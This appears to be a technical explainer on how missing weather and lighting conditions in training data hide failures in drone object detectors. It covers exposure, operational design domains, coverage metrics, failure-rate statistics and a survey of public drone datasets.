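# Missing conditions in the training data of drone vision systems: glare, dust, snow and eclipse light

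## How a drone's vision depends on its training conditions

Many drones interpret their camera images with software trained on examples. The central component is usually a detector, a neural network that marks objects in an image and gives each one a class, such as "person" or "car", and a confidence score. Drone makers use detectors to find people on the ground, avoid obstacles and other aircraft, and choose places to land. To train a detector, engineers collect images, have people label them, and adjust the network until its output matches the labels. The detector therefore works best on images that resemble those in its training set.

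It is hard to guarantee that a drone's training images resemble what it will record outdoors. Low sun, blowing dust, snow cover and darkness are operating conditions, which are states of the surroundings that change what the sensors record. Image collections often contain few examples of these conditions, so a detector can score well throughout development and still miss a person the first time it is used in snow.

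Amazon's MK30 delivery drone, for example, flies out at 180 to 279 feet (about 55 to 85 metres) above the ground, descends vertically to a stationary hover and drops its package, according to a draft environmental assessment by the FAA, the US aviation regulator. Before the drop, the drone has to establish that nobody is below it. Amazon writes that its drones scan the area with cameras and radar for people, animals, obstacles and unsuitable terrain, and look for another spot nearby if the first is not clear. Elsewhere, Amazon adds that the perception software uses machine learning trained to identify humans, animals, obstacles and other aircraft. The steps below describe a generic drone of this type, not Amazon's design.

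### From light to the decision to drop

The lens focuses light from the yard onto a grid of pixels, and each pixel collects light for a set exposure time. Once a pixel fills up, it saturates, and more light doesn't change its value. If a pixel collects very little light, its value is mostly random noise. The camera can amplify weak signals (engineers call this gain), but that amplifies the noise too.

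Automatic exposure tries to keep the image between these limits. Turkar, Kim and Dantu (2025), in *Active Illumination Control in Low-Light Environments using NightHawk*, explain that the usual method aims for an average brightness of about 50%, or 128 on a scale that ends at 255. Kim, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Depth-guided Multi-view Exposure Bracketing for HDR Robot Vision*, print a simple version of such a rule for a ground robot:

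new exposure = old exposure × (target brightness ÷ average brightness of the previous frame)

The camera then limits the result to the range its hardware allows. Because the formula uses the average of the whole image, a large bright patch can leave a small dark person underexposed. The formula also uses the previous frame, so after a sudden change in light the exposure is wrong for at least one frame.

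The image then goes to the detector, which returns boxes with classes and scores. The software discards every box that scores below a confidence threshold and must turn the rest into a flight decision. *See&Say* (Ghazanfari and Wei, 2026) describes an experimental system for doing this. The system marks a pixel as unsafe if a detector's hazard map reaches 0.5 there or if a second map, of estimated depth, shows uneven ground. It then lays circles over the scene and keeps a circle as a candidate drop zone if, for example, at least 95% of its pixels are safe. A further model ranks the remaining circles. Seen from directly overhead, a standing adult covers roughly 0.15 square metres, about 2% of a circle three metres across, so a circle could pass the 95% test alone even if the detector had correctly found a person in it.

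Detector errors create two different hazards. If the detector misses a person, the drone may release a package onto them or descend towards them. If it reports a person who is not there, the drone moves aside, waits or returns home with the package. One false alarm does little harm, but frequent ones drain the battery and make the flight path erratic. Martiros (2020), then head of autonomy at the drone maker Skydio, warned in *Tackling Extreme Visual Conditions for Autonomous UAVs In the Wild* that missed obstacles cause crashes and false positives make a drone unpredictable. Lowering the detector's confidence threshold reduces the number of missed people but increases false alarms, and it does not help when the detector assigns no box to a person at all.

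Recall is the share of real objects that the detector finds, and precision is the share of its reports that are correct. The standard accuracy score, mean average precision (mAP), combines them. For each class, the tester gradually lowers the detector's confidence threshold, plots precision against recall and takes the area under the curve, then averages these areas over the classes. mAP is useful for comparing detectors but is a poor guide to the drop decision, because the drone flies with one threshold and missing a person matters far more than missing a bicycle.

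Ghazanfari and Wei found that detectors can score well on some measures while missing most hazards. They took two common detectors, trained them further on VisDrone, a public set of aerial images with ten object categories, and ran them on 120 frames from three suburban scenes in Virginia. The detectors left practically every safe pixel unmarked, and their precision exceeded 95%, but their recall over unsafe pixels was about 8%. The cause was hazards outside the ten categories, not weather. When Ghazanfari and Wei gave another detector, one that accepts any list of object names, a complete list instead of the VisDrone one, its share of correct verdicts on the landing pad rose from 48% to 92%. Three yards are a small sample, but the gap is too wide to attribute to chance. Weather missing from the training data could cause the same problem, where the output looks clean because the detector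 reports so little.

### Why ordinary testing hides a missing condition

The concept paper on machine learning from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) explains that a cost function measures the difference between the network's output and the label, and the algorithm adjusts the network's parameters to reduce that difference. Images missing from the training set have no effect on this adjustment. If every person in the training set stands on grass or asphalt, the network may come to depend on the contrast between clothing and a dark background, and the cost function will not penalise this.

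*Certified ML Object Detection for Surveillance Missions* (Belcaid, Bonnafous and colleagues, 2024) documents the same risk in the development of a ground camera that looks for intruding drones. In the first dataset, 70% of the objects were in a narrow area at the centre of the image. The developers warned that the network could learn to associate a target with its position, and they produced new images with the objects moved around. They could fix this bias because they had plotted the objects' positions, but such a plot would not show whether the dataset lacked images of snow.

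Developers normally hold back some labelled images to test the finished network, as Belcaid and colleagues did when they split their final collection into training, validation and test sets. This shows whether the network has merely memorised its examples, but it cannot reveal a condition that is missing from the whole collection, because the test set lacks it too. A test set without snow gives the delivery drone a recall figure that doesn't measure its performance in snow but looks just as good as one that does. Video makes the test even less reliable if neighbouring frames of one flight end up in both the training and test sets, because the test then contains near-copies of training images.

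This problem is called distribution shift, a difference between the mix of inputs in training and the mix in service. An input unlike anything in the training data is called out-of-distribution. The shift can be modest, as when low sun is more common in December flights than in the training data, or total, as when a drone meets a dust storm and the training data contains none.

To judge whether training data has the right mix of conditions, engineers need an operational design domain (ODD), a written list of the operating conditions, with their ranges, under which a learned component should work. *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems*, a 2023 paper on autonomous aircraft, calls for an exhaustive list that also gives the expected proportion of each condition. Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical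 AI-Based Systems from Data*, stress that the ODD should also include the relations between parameters. For example, a delivery drone may be able to tolerate low sun or snow cover alone, but not low sun over snow.

EASA treats the ODD as the framework for both selecting training data and monitoring data in flight, and calls a correct and complete ODD a prerequisite for good datasets. *Can Urban Air Mobility become reality?* (2023), from DLR, the German Aerospace Center, describes a runtime monitor, software that compares conditions during flight with those expected and met during development. Any mistake in the ODD affects both the training data and the monitoring. Belcaid and colleagues publish part of their ODD, which allows operation from 6 am to 10 pm in lighting from "sunny" to "slightly cloudy". In a European winter, several of those hours are dark. The full document may well settle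 whether the drone can fly then, but the example shows how two sensible ranges can leave some conditions unclear when combined.

### What glare, dust, snow and darkness do to the sensors

**Glare and reflections.** Direct sun, or its reflection from a wet driveway or a car roof, saturates part of the image. It can also raise the average brightness, which lowers the automatic exposure and darkens everything else. *Operational Risk Factors in Computer Vision*, part of the documentation for NRTK, a toolkit that simulates image faults, lists both effects. Bright light can also cause lens flare. *Disentangle Nighttime Lens Flares* (2025) explains that light scattered inside the lens makes a glow, and light bouncing between the lens elements makes further bright artefacts. According to *PaniCar* (2025), flare typically appears when a bright source is within or just outside the frame. *FlareX* (2025)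 includes street images in which flare hid bicycles and motorcycles from a detector and led it to label bicycles as motorcycles, but these images were selected and don't show how often such errors happen. Anti-reflective coatings help, though *DFDNet* (2025) notes that they cannot remove every reflection and tend to fail against extremely bright sources. Still water and glass add mirror images, so a detector may mark a person where there is only a reflection.

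**Airborne dust.** Dust between the camera and the ground scatters away some of the light from objects below and adds scattered daylight to the image. *FogDrive* (2026), a synthetic driving dataset, models the equivalent effect in fog with the standard formula. The recorded brightness is J·t + A·(1 − t), where J is the brightness of the object in clear air, A is the brightness of the haze, and t = exp(−βd) is the fraction of light that survives distance d at haze density β. Contrast is multiplied by t. At the dataset's densest setting (50 metres of visibility), β is 0.06 per metre, and a person 30 metres below the drone keeps about 17% of their contrast. At the lightest setting (165 metres), they keep about 58%. Real dust is patchier than the formula assumes, and a drone's own rotors can stir it up during descent.

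Lidar sends out laser pulses and times their return. Dust reflects some of the pulse, so the sensor records points in empty air. *Autoware in Construction* (2026) reports that on a building site, a dense cloud nearby dominated the measurement when the lidar was set to keep the strongest echo of each pulse. Keeping the last echo instead preserved more of the ground and other surfaces beyond the cloud, and filtering out weak echoes reduced false detections. *GO* (2025), an off-road dataset, attributes the vulnerability of cameras and lidar to their short operating wavelengths and recommends gathering radar data as well.

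**Snow and seasonal change.** Automatic exposure makes snow scenes too dark because it renders white as mid-grey. If snow raises the average brightness from 50% to 90%, the exposure rule above cuts the exposure to five-ninths, and a person in a dark coat comes out 44% darker than on bare ground. Snow also buries kerbs, paths and pad markings, and leaves large areas without texture. It changes the background behind every object, which matters if the network was trained on images of people against lawns. Milder seasonal changes occur every year without snow, as trees lose their leaves and shadows lengthen.

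In low light, a camera must expose for longer, which blurs anything that moves relative to the camera, or raise the gain, which adds noise. Kim and colleagues cap exposure at about 50 milliseconds on their robot. A drone travelling at 10 metres per second covers half a metre in that time. Hovering reduces the blur, but the drone's swaying and people's walking still cause some. In very dim light, neither adjustment is enough. When Turkar and colleagues sent a legged robot into a 66-metre culvert without a lamp, automatic exposure reached its maximum settings and their measure of image usefulness fell almost to zero. Lidar supplies its own light and infrared cameras can record heat, so Randieri, Ganesh and colleagues (2025), in *Aerial Autonomy Under Adversity*, rate both as useful at night. They also report that heavy rain, fog and smoke degrade lidar.

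### Three causes of failure

If the delivery drone misses a person in one of these conditions, there are three possible causes, and a fix for one may not help with another.

A **coverage gap** is an operating condition that occurs in service but is absent or scarce in the training and test data. Suppose the ODD includes snow-covered ground, but the team made all its data-collection flights between April and October. The camera records a person on snow clearly enough for a human to spot them, but the detector still gives a low score. The right remedy is to add labelled images of people on snow to both the training and test sets. Until then, the operator can keep the drone away from snow. The gap is fairly easy to find, because the team can compare the ODD with the dates and weather of its flights.

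Comparing the dataset with the ODD cannot reveal a **specification gap**, because the condition is missing from the ODD itself. The NRTK table of risk factors shows how this could happen. It assigns mist, fog and snow to ground and sea systems but not to drones, and it has no row for airborne dust. A designer who copied only the entries marked for drones or for all platforms would leave all four conditions out of the ODD, and a dataset could still match that ODD perfectly. Testing can miss the same conditions. Amazon describes making a long list of hazards and creating a test for each, which is a sound procedure but covers only the hazards on the list. Collecting more images of the listed conditions will not help either. Someone has to discover the missing condition from accident reports, flight logs or a systematic hazard analysis, and then either add it to the ODD or forbid flight in it.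 Developers have had little help with this. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026), which has DLR authors, notes that EASA makes the ODD central but offers no further guidance on how to define it.

**Sensor loss** is a failure in which the sensor never records the needed signal. *High Dynamic Range Modulo Imaging for Robust Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2025) simulates it by saturating images to different degrees. At one level, a detector found a person in the image with full brightness range but missed the same person in the saturated version. At higher levels, it found no objects in the saturated images. Where every pixel has the maximum value, a person and the pavement are identical in the image, and no number of labelled examples can teach a network to separate them. Training might at best teach it to flag the region as unusable.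 The remedy has to be a camera with a wider brightness range, a different viewing angle, another kind of sensor, or a rule against dropping when the drone cannot check.

Sensor loss is harder to distinguish from software loss than the definition suggests. *Fog-FWL* (2026) examines lidar that stores the whole returning light signal instead of a few peaks. In dense fog, the usual peak-finding step discards most of the returns from real objects. An engineer who looked only at the processed points would conclude that the lidar had recorded nothing, even though the loss happened in software. It is therefore worth checking the rawest data available before buying a new sensor. If the person can be recovered from that data, the next step is to check whether the ODD names the condition, and then whether the dataset contains it.

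Low sun can cause three kinds of failure on the same aircraft. Mild glare may be rare in the dataset, and glare from wet ground may be missing from the operational design domain (ODD). Where glare fully saturates part of the image, neither more training data nor a broader ODD can recover the lost detail.

### Learned recognition and everything else on board

Some drone vision failures have causes other than training data. Wing's *Do delivery drones have cameras?* describes sensors that measure the distance to the ground and nearby obstacles to build a three-dimensional map, and learned models that sort what lies below into roads, trees and other categories. Martiros explained that Skydio's drones also estimated their own position by tracking points from image to image and combining them with data from motion sensors. Snow can leave too few points to track, and training on more labelled pictures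 of people on snow would not fix that.

A second method can find hazards that a detector misses. In Ghazanfari and Wei's yards, the map of uneven ground alone reached a recall of about 62% over unsafe pixels, compared with 8% for the VisDrone-trained detectors. But another learned network produced that map from the same camera images, so glare that blinds the camera disables both methods. Radar fails under different conditions, which makes it a more useful complement to the detector, although Randieri and colleagues note that its resolution is coarser.

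The published evidence also mixes cameras carried by drones with cameras used to detect drones. Belcaid and colleagues' system stands on the ground and searches for small objects, often against the sky. The sun can be in its frame, while snow on the ground may hardly matter. A delivery drone looking straight down has nearly the opposite problem. Much of the work on dust, fog and flare comes from research on cars and ground robots. The optics still apply to drones, since a saturated pixel is the same on any platform, but the recall figures don't, because they depend on viewpoint, distance and background as well as the weather.

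## What probability and coverage measures say about missing conditions

A detector's error rate is an average over the conditions in which someone measured it. Let p(c) be the share of flight time that a drone spends in condition c, and R(c) the error rate in that condition. If the conditions don't overlap and together fill all the flight time, the overall error rate is

R = Σ p(c) × R(c)

Suppose the delivery drone's detector makes errors on 2% of images in ordinary light and 60% of images in dust, and dust fills 0.1% of flight time. The overall error rate is 0.999 × 2% + 0.001 × 60%, or about 2.06%. A random test set of 10,000 images would contain about ten dusty ones and produce about 206 errors, compared with 200 for a detector unaffected by dust. That count typically varies by 14 through chance, so nobody would notice the six extra errors. The tester would need more than 200,000 images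 to detect the difference, and would have to know the 2% rate exactly beforehand.

The shares p(c) also depend on place and season. At a new site where dust is present for 20% of flight time, the same detector has an overall error rate of 13.6%. If the test set has no dusty images, the dust term drops out of the sum.

Reporting R(c) separately for each condition and deliberately collecting images of the rare ones is much better, but a team can only do this for conditions it has thought of. Three hundred independent dusty images would be enough to estimate the 60% error rate to within about six percentage points, whereas a random sample would need about 300,000 images to include that many.

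### Clean records and unseen conditions

If a system's true failure rate is q and the trials are independent, the chance of no failures in n trials is (1 − q)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for q gives an upper bound of roughly 3/n, known as the rule of three. An operator who makes 3,000 drops without missing a person can therefore conclude, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below about 0.1%.

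This conclusion holds only if the trials are independent and are a random sample of the flights the drone will make in service. Video frames of one person on one lawn are not independent, so 3,000 of them are closer to one trial than to 3,000. If the crew runs no trials on dusty days, the bound applies only to flying without dust.

Zero flights in dust give no bound on the failure rate q. With n = 0, (1 − q)ⁿ equals 1 for every q, so the record is as consistent with a detector that misses everybody in dust as with a perfect one. Three dusty flights without a failure lower the exact bound only to 63%. The operator needs about 300 independent dusty flights without a failure to lower it to 1%.

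A random sample of flights with no dust still puts a likely upper limit on how common dust is. If none of 3,000 randomly chosen flights encountered dust, it probably affects fewer than 0.1% of flights, and even a detector that always fails in dust would add no more than that to the overall failure rate. Whether this is good enough depends on how many flights the service makes, since 0.1% of a million deliveries is 1,000.

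The Good–Turing method estimates the chance that the next observation will be of a kind not seen before. It divides the number of kinds seen exactly once by the total number of observations. Suppose an operator sorts 2,000 flights by light, ground cover and state of the air, and 14 of the resulting kinds occur only once. The estimate is 14/2,000, so about 0.7% of future flights should meet a kind of condition that is not in the log. The method works because, if each flight were removed from the log in turn, the other 1,999 would lack its kind in only those 14 cases.

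Good–Turing needs the same random sampling as the rule of three. A team that flies only between April and October may see every summer condition many times, get an estimate close to zero, and then encounter snow in December. The estimate also depends on how finely the team sorts its flights. If the team groups dust with haze, a single dusty flight no longer counts as a condition seen only once, and the estimate falls. Sorting flights by every degree of sun elevation makes nearly every flight unique, and the estimate approaches 100%. Even with sensible categories, the estimate gives only the total probability of all unseen conditions, and does not show which conditions are missing or how badly the detector would perform in them.

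### Counting combinations of conditions

Combinatorial coverage, a measure from software testing, is the share of all possible combinations of condition values, taken two or more at a time, that appear in a dataset. It avoids the sampling problem because it ignores how often conditions occur. *Combinatorial Coverage Difference Measurement* (Kuhn, Raunak and Kacker, 2021), a draft paper from the US standards institute NIST, cites a series of studies in which one or two input parameters caused most software failures, and three or more caused progressively fewer. If that pattern holds, testing every pair of values finds most faults with a fraction of the tests needed to cover every full combination.

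Even experienced engineers leave pairs out. Kuhn and his co-authors describe nearly 7,500 tests for a NASA spacecraft that engineers wrote using their judgement, and which still did not include every pair. At the train maker Bombardier Transportation, hand-written tests covered 78.6% of pairs on average, 57% of triples and 13% of six-way combinations. The same paper gives an example close to drones, in which a small vehicle simulation may include snow under cloudy skies and dry weather under sunny skies, but never snow under sunny skies.

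With n factors of v values each, there are C(n, t) × vᵗ combinations of t values, where C(n, t) is the number of ways to choose t factors out of n. Suppose the delivery team describes each image by eight factors: light, ground cover, airborne particles, precipitation, wind, drone height, and the posture and clothing of the person below. Each factor has four values, and for simplicity every pair of values can occur. There are 28 ways to choose two factors, each with 16 pairs of values, which makes 448 pairs. Each image contains 28 of them, so a dataset needs at least 16 images to cover them all. Covering every full combination of the eight factors would take 65,536 images.

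Now suppose the dataset has no snow. Snow is one of the four values of ground cover, and it forms a pair with each of the four values of each of the other seven factors, so 28 pairs are missing. Pairwise coverage is then at most 420/448, or 93.75%. That score is high for a dataset with no snow, but the list of missing pairs makes the problem obvious because all 28 include snow.

If the team had never listed snow, the same images could score 420 out of 420, or 100%. Teams are more likely to leave out eclipse light. A team might list bright sun, overcast, dusk and night as the values for light, collect all 448 pairs and score 100% with no eclipse images. Adding eclipse light as a fifth value would create 28 more pairs and lower the score to 448/476, about 94%, even though the images and detector were the same. Combinatorial coverage can therefore find missing combinations of listed values (a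 coverage gap), but not a condition the team never listed (a specification gap).

A full coverage score also does not show that the data contains enough images of each pair, since one image covers a pair but a detector may need hundreds to learn from. In *Combinatorial Testing Applications for Artificial Intelligence Metacognition*, Lanus and Freeman (2025) acknowledge that the early measures only recorded whether a combination was present, although learning depends on how often it appears. They describe work on frequency-based versions as preliminary.

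Pairs of conditions may not be enough for vision either. *Learning Capability Boundaries of Vehicle Perception under Adverse Weather* (2026) reports an experiment with 7,481 road images and three detectors. The researchers edited fog, low light, rain, falling snow and ground snow into the images at nine strengths, alone and in combination, and set a minimum for a score that combines precision and recall. The detectors fell below the minimum in 5 of 15 series with one condition, 19 of 27 with two and 19 of 21 with three. Part of this increase follows from the test design, because each series with two conditions includes images where only one of them is active. But the five single-condition failures could account for at most 18 of the 19 failures with two conditions, so at least one detector failed only when two conditions coincided. The weather was synthetic, and results from road images are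 weak evidence of a drone's absolute error rates. The experiment still gives reason to doubt that a detector that copes with each condition separately will cope with them together.

*M³-Test* (2026), a study of systems that answer questions about images, points out that the choice of factors also changes what a pairwise score guarantees. If the delivery team records the type and strength of weather as separate factors, full pairwise coverage requires dust at dusk, thick weather at dusk and thick dust, but not thick dust at dusk. If the team records "thick dust" as one value of a single weather factor, full pairwise coverage does require thick dust at dusk.

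### Comparing training data with service data

It is often easier to compare two collections of images than to list every possible condition. Lanus, Freeman and colleagues (2021), in *Combinatorial Testing Metrics for Machine Learning*, defined a measure for this called set-difference combinatorial coverage. If S is the set of combinations in the training data and T is the set in the data from the new setting, the measure is

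|T \ S| ÷ |T|

or the share of the combinations in T that do not occur in S. Zero means that the training data contains every combination in the new data, and one means that it contains none. If a winter's flight logs contain 300 pairs of conditions and the training data lacks 24 of them, the result is 8%. The list of those 24 pairs is more useful than the percentage, because it shows the team what to photograph.

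Cody, Adams and colleagues (2020) give the main demonstration in *Artificial Intelligence Certification in Operational Environments*, using overhead images of California and a network that decides whether an image contains a plane. They described each image by 12 colour statistics (the mean and variance of its red, green, blue, hue, saturation and brightness) and sorted each statistic into three ranges. Pairing every range with the label "plane" or "no plane" gave 12 × 3 × 2 = 72 possible pairs. The images from Southern California contained 60 of these and the images from Northern California 67. Eight of the northern pairs (12%) were missing in the south, but only one of the southern pairs (2%) was missing in the north.

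Accuracy followed the same pattern. A network trained on southern images did worse in the north, while one trained on northern images lost no accuracy in the south. This was surprising because the southern collection was larger. *Measurements to Improve AI/ML Training Data Sets*, a summary by NIST and Virginia Tech researchers, gives its size as 21,151 images, against 10,849 for the northern one. All eight missing pairs involved planes. For example, the southern collection had dark images and planes, but no planes in dark images. A drone dataset could similarly have many snowy gardens and many people, but no people in snow. To catch this, a team must count the object's class as one of the factors.

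Two transfers between one pair of collections are weak evidence, since the measure had an even chance of being right by luck. Cody and his co-authors also tried to repair the network using missing combinations, this time of five values. Its accuracy in the north rose from 93% to 97% when they added 157 northern images containing missing combinations to the training set, and to 95% when they instead added 157 random northern images. However, they tested each network on the remaining northern images, so moving 157 unfamiliar images into the training set also made the test easier. That alone could raise accuracy by as much as 1.4 points, most of the two-point advantage over random images.

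A later experiment tested the measure on rotation, a condition that the researchers could control exactly. In *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing*, Cody, Lanus and colleagues (2022) trained a network on 9,000 upright handwritten digits and showed it digits rotated by up to 90 degrees. Its accuracy fell from 99% to 17%. They described each image by four factors: the digit, whether it has a closed loop, how dense the ink is, and where the image falls on a map that a second network made by compressing the images.

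As the rotation increased from 15 to 90 degrees, accuracy fell and the share of upright combinations missing from the rotated images rose steadily from 4% to 28%. A drone designer would want the opposite measure, the share of combinations in the new images that the training data lacks, but that stayed between 5% and 10% at every angle while accuracy fell sharply. Checking individual images for new pairs predicted errors better. At 45 degrees, the network was right on 49% of images whose pairs had all occurred in training and on 18% of those with at least one new pair. New pairs were therefore a useful warning sign, but the network often got images without them wrong too. At 90 degrees, it was right on only 21% of images whose pairs had all occurred in training.

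The experiment also shows that coverage may not track error when a team leaves out the factor that matters. Loops and ink density hardly change when a digit rotates, so position on the map was the only factor sensitive to rotation. In early trials without it, the researchers found no correlation between coverage and error.

Lanus and Freeman describe a procedure for finding which recorded factors matter. A team builds a test set with every combination, removes one combination from the training data, and retrains the network from scratch on the same number of images. It then compares the network's performance on test images with and without that combination. Lanus, Lee and Freeman (2024), in a talk with the same title as the digit paper, report the results for a detector of aircraft in satellite images. Landscape type, hour of day and image resolution affected both precision and recall. Season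 affected recall but not precision, and camera tilt had no clear effect on either. The result for season is weak (p = 0.038) because it is one of 15 such comparisons in the talk. For drones, the procedure is a good way to decide which weather records to keep, but a team can only remove a condition that it has labelled.

### Checking an ODD and deriving one from data

EASA wants test data to cover the whole ODD, and *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems* (Stefani, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to check this. Engineers first merge closely related parameters, such as the type and intensity of precipitation. They then work out how the remaining parameters depend on each other, and delete combinations that cannot occur or do not matter for safety. Next they divide each parameter into intervals, or bins, which are narrower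 where small changes matter more. Coverage is the share of the remaining bin combinations that contain at least one recorded scenario. The target is 100%, so the engineers turn each empty combination into a new scenario to run. This measure is stricter than pairwise coverage because it counts combinations of all the parameters.

The team tested the method on VerticalCAS, a collision avoidance system that advises pilots to climb or descend. It has no camera. Its inputs are the height difference between two aircraft, their two vertical speeds, the time until they are closest and the previous advice. Dividing these into 100, 32, 32, 60 and 9 bins gives 55,296,000 combinations. The team cut this to 192,000 by using only one bin each for the other aircraft's vertical speed and the previous advice.

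They then applied two constraints from the physics of the encounter. One deletes height differences too large to close in the time left. If the aircraft can close the gap at no more than 3,200 feet per minute and a near miss means a separation of 100 feet, the largest height difference that matters t seconds before the closest point is

100 + (3,200 ÷ 60) × t feet, up to the ODD's limit of 1,500 feet

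The other constraint removes encounters in which the aircraft are already moving apart vertically. Together, the two constraints left 76,416 combinations, 60% fewer than before. The team's 1.97 million rows of data from earlier simulations covered 2,001 of these, or 2.62%, which shows how little of an ODD a large dataset can cover. The low figure is not a criticism of the collision avoidance system, since nobody had designed those simulations for coverage.

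Stefani and colleagues' claim that the reduction preserves all safety-relevant combinations holds only for the encounters they considered, in which the other aircraft flies level. They used one bin for its vertical speed partly because their scenarios never varied it. A dataset could therefore reach 100% coverage without ever showing the other aircraft climbing or descending, and some of the encounters deleted as "moving apart" would be dangerous if that aircraft could manoeuvre. A team can easily repeat this mistake with weather. If every recorded flight took place over bare ground, ground cover looks constant, and removing it from the analysis seems harmless.

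The paper describes other limits of its method. A bin counts as covered after one scenario, even if the system behaved incorrectly in it. The method also needs parameters with a numerical or ordered scale, so it could include snow depth and dust density but not an unordered list of surface types.

Christensen and colleagues work in the opposite direction and derive the ODD from recorded data. They treat each recorded set of conditions as a point in a space with one dimension per parameter. A bell-shaped function, called a kernel, surrounds each point. Its value is 1 at the point itself and falls towards 0 with distance:

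aᵢ = exp(−½ × Σ (distance along each parameter ÷ width)²)

To judge a new set of conditions, the method combines the values from all N recorded points into one score, the affinity:

affinity = 1 − (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂) … (1 − a_N)

If one recorded flight contributes 0.6, another 0.5 and the rest nothing, the affinity is 1 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8. Conditions belong to the ODD if their affinity reaches a threshold, which the engineers set using held-back recorded data. Kernels are wide where records are dense and narrow around isolated ones, so a single unusual flight does not add a large region to the ODD. If the engineers know certain conditions are outside the ODD, the method shrinks the nearby kernels until the affinity there is low enough to exclude them.

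This approach can represent gaps inside the data. In one test, the researchers removed a region from the vertical collision avoidance data and checked how much of it each method would wrongly accept. The convex hull, the smallest shape without dents that encloses all the points, accepted 54.7% of the region. The kernels accepted 4.2%, and 0.55% once they had the region's points marked as forbidden. If a drone had flown in low sun over bare ground and in high sun over deep snow, the kernels would be much less likely than the hull to accept low sun over deep snow just because it lies between recorded values.

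The team also tested the method on artificial shapes in 2 to 12 dimensions and on two collision avoidance datasets whose ODD was already known. One dataset had 622,110 recorded points for vertical manoeuvres, and the other had 385,925 for horizontal ones. More than 99% of the validation points that the method accepted lay inside the known ODD. But at a threshold meant to exclude no more than 10% of valid conditions, it excluded about 41% in the vertical case and 54% in the horizontal case. The 10% limit applies to new conditions drawn in the same way as the recorded ones, and the records did not cover large parts of the known ODD.

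For a drone operator, this error is on the cautious side. A team with only summer data would derive an ODD without snow, so the drone would stay on the ground in winter. The opposite error can also occur, since unsafe conditions in the data remain in the derived ODD, as Christensen and colleagues note. If the team later uses the derived ODD to audit its dataset, the two will match almost by construction, and the audit will not reveal that snow is missing. To detect the gap, the team needs an ODD written by experts or service logs from another source.

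### Factors that nobody recorded

Neither method can reveal a factor that is missing from the log. Suppose the delivery drone's log records the light level, sun elevation, temperature and height of each flight, but not dust. One flight takes place in clear air and another in thick dust, with the same four readings. In the method of Stefani and colleagues, both flights fall into the same bin, and the clear flight alone is enough to cover it. In the kernel method, both flights are the same point and get the same high affinity.

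The same is true of pairwise coverage, its set-difference form and the Good–Turing estimate. A measure that uses only recorded values gives the same result for two datasets that differ only in an unrecorded factor. More data or narrower bins would not change this.

Missing eclipse light is easier to find than missing dust because drones can record light levels. The log may contain bright flights at noon and dim flights at dusk, but none in dim light with the sun high. The kernel method would give that combination a low affinity, even though each value appears in the log. The bin method would list it as uncovered, unless an engineer had deleted it as impossible. An engineer could easily make that mistake because a high sun normally means bright light. Stefani and colleagues suggest converting categories such as "time of day" into ranges of illuminance, which would also hide the gap if the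 team used typical values for each hour instead of measured light levels.

The team has to get information about dust from another source. Weather archives can supply visibility, wind and snow depth for past flights if the log includes the time and place. The image itself can also help, as in the digit experiment, where the compressed map substituted for an unlisted rotation.

Unexplained variation in errors can also point to a missing condition. Suppose a team groups flights with the same recorded conditions and finds that the detector usually spots 95 out of 100 different people. Chance would move that figure by about two from flight to flight, so if the detector spots only 70 on one flight, the images are worth checking and might show dust. This works only if the collection includes labelled images from a flight through dust.

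## Which conditions public drone datasets contain

Measuring coverage requires a record of the conditions in each image, and most public drone datasets have at best a partial one. Developers often start from these datasets, as Ghazanfari and Wei did when they trained detectors on VisDrone. Public datasets are evidence of what a developer can train on, but not of what Amazon or Wing holds in its own archives.

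Four of the main collections show the ground from a drone. VisDrone has 10,209 still images and 263 video clips from 14 Chinese cities. Zhu, Wen and colleagues (2020) write in *Detection and Tracking Meet Drones Challenge* that it covers "various weather and lighting conditions", but the labels on its still images record only each object's class and how much of it is out of sight. UAVDT, from *The Unmanned Aerial Vehicle Benchmark* (Du, Qi and colleagues, 2018), has about 80,000 video frames of urban traffic, and the weather label on each video is daylight, night or fog. *HazyDet* (Feng, Chen and colleagues, 2024) contains 11,000 images with computer-generated haze and 600 photographs of real fog. *Ongoing Work* (Slagel, Lehman and colleagues) describes a NASA dataset for medical drones, made by filming four people and a dummy from a drone at 50 to 200 feet (15 to 61 metres).

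Two collections come from simulators. *DDOS* (Kolbeinsson and Mikolajczyk) contains 34,000 frames from 340 ten-second drone flights among wires, fences and trees. *AVOIDDS* (Smyers, Katz and colleagues, 2023) contains 72,000 images of other aircraft seen from the air.

The remaining three show drones or other aircraft, mostly from the ground. Steininger, Widhalm and colleagues took about 42,000 frames from YouTube videos for *The Aircraft Context Dataset*. Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2021) recorded 318 pairs of visible and thermal videos of drones for *Anti-UAV*. Rouhi, Patel and colleagues (2025) collected 39,516 images, mostly of distant drones, for *LRDDv2*.

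In the table, "absent" means the dataset cannot contain the condition because of how the team made the images. "Not recorded" means the dataset's paper neither documents the condition nor rules it out.

| Dataset | Objects to find | Low sun or glare | Airborne dust | Snow or season | Night | Rapid light change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VisDrone | People, vehicles | Not recorded | Not recorded | Not recorded | Real | Not recorded |
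| UAVDT | Vehicles | Not recorded | Not recorded | Not recorded | Real | Not recorded |
| HazyDet | Vehicles | Not recorded | Not recorded | Not recorded | Not recorded | Absent (separate images) |
| NASA medical drone | People | Not recorded | Not recorded | Not recorded | Not recorded | Not recorded |
| DDOS | Obstacles | Synthetic (wet roads) | Absent | Synthetic | Synthetic (brightly lit) | Not recorded |
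| AVOIDDS | Aircraft | Synthetic (low sun) | Absent | Absent (one date) | Absent | Absent (separate images) |
| Aircraft Context | Aircraft, drones | Not recorded | Not recorded | Real (too few) | Not recorded | Not recorded |
| Anti-UAV | Drones | Not recorded | Not recorded | Not recorded | Real | Not recorded |
| LRDDv2 | Drones | Real | Not recorded | Not recorded | Real (evening) | Not recorded |

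Of the 45 entries, 29 are "not recorded", and no dataset documents airborne dust. Nearly all the "absent" entries belong to the two simulated datasets, because a simulator produces only the weather that someone selects. An outdoor camera can capture dust or snow without anyone noting it. UAVDT, for example, has no label for dust, so footage of a dusty afternoon would have to be labelled "daylight" or "fog".

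Only VisDrone and the NASA dataset have labels for people seen from above, and neither records snow, dust or glare. A developer of the delivery drone therefore could not use any of the nine datasets to look up images of people in those conditions.

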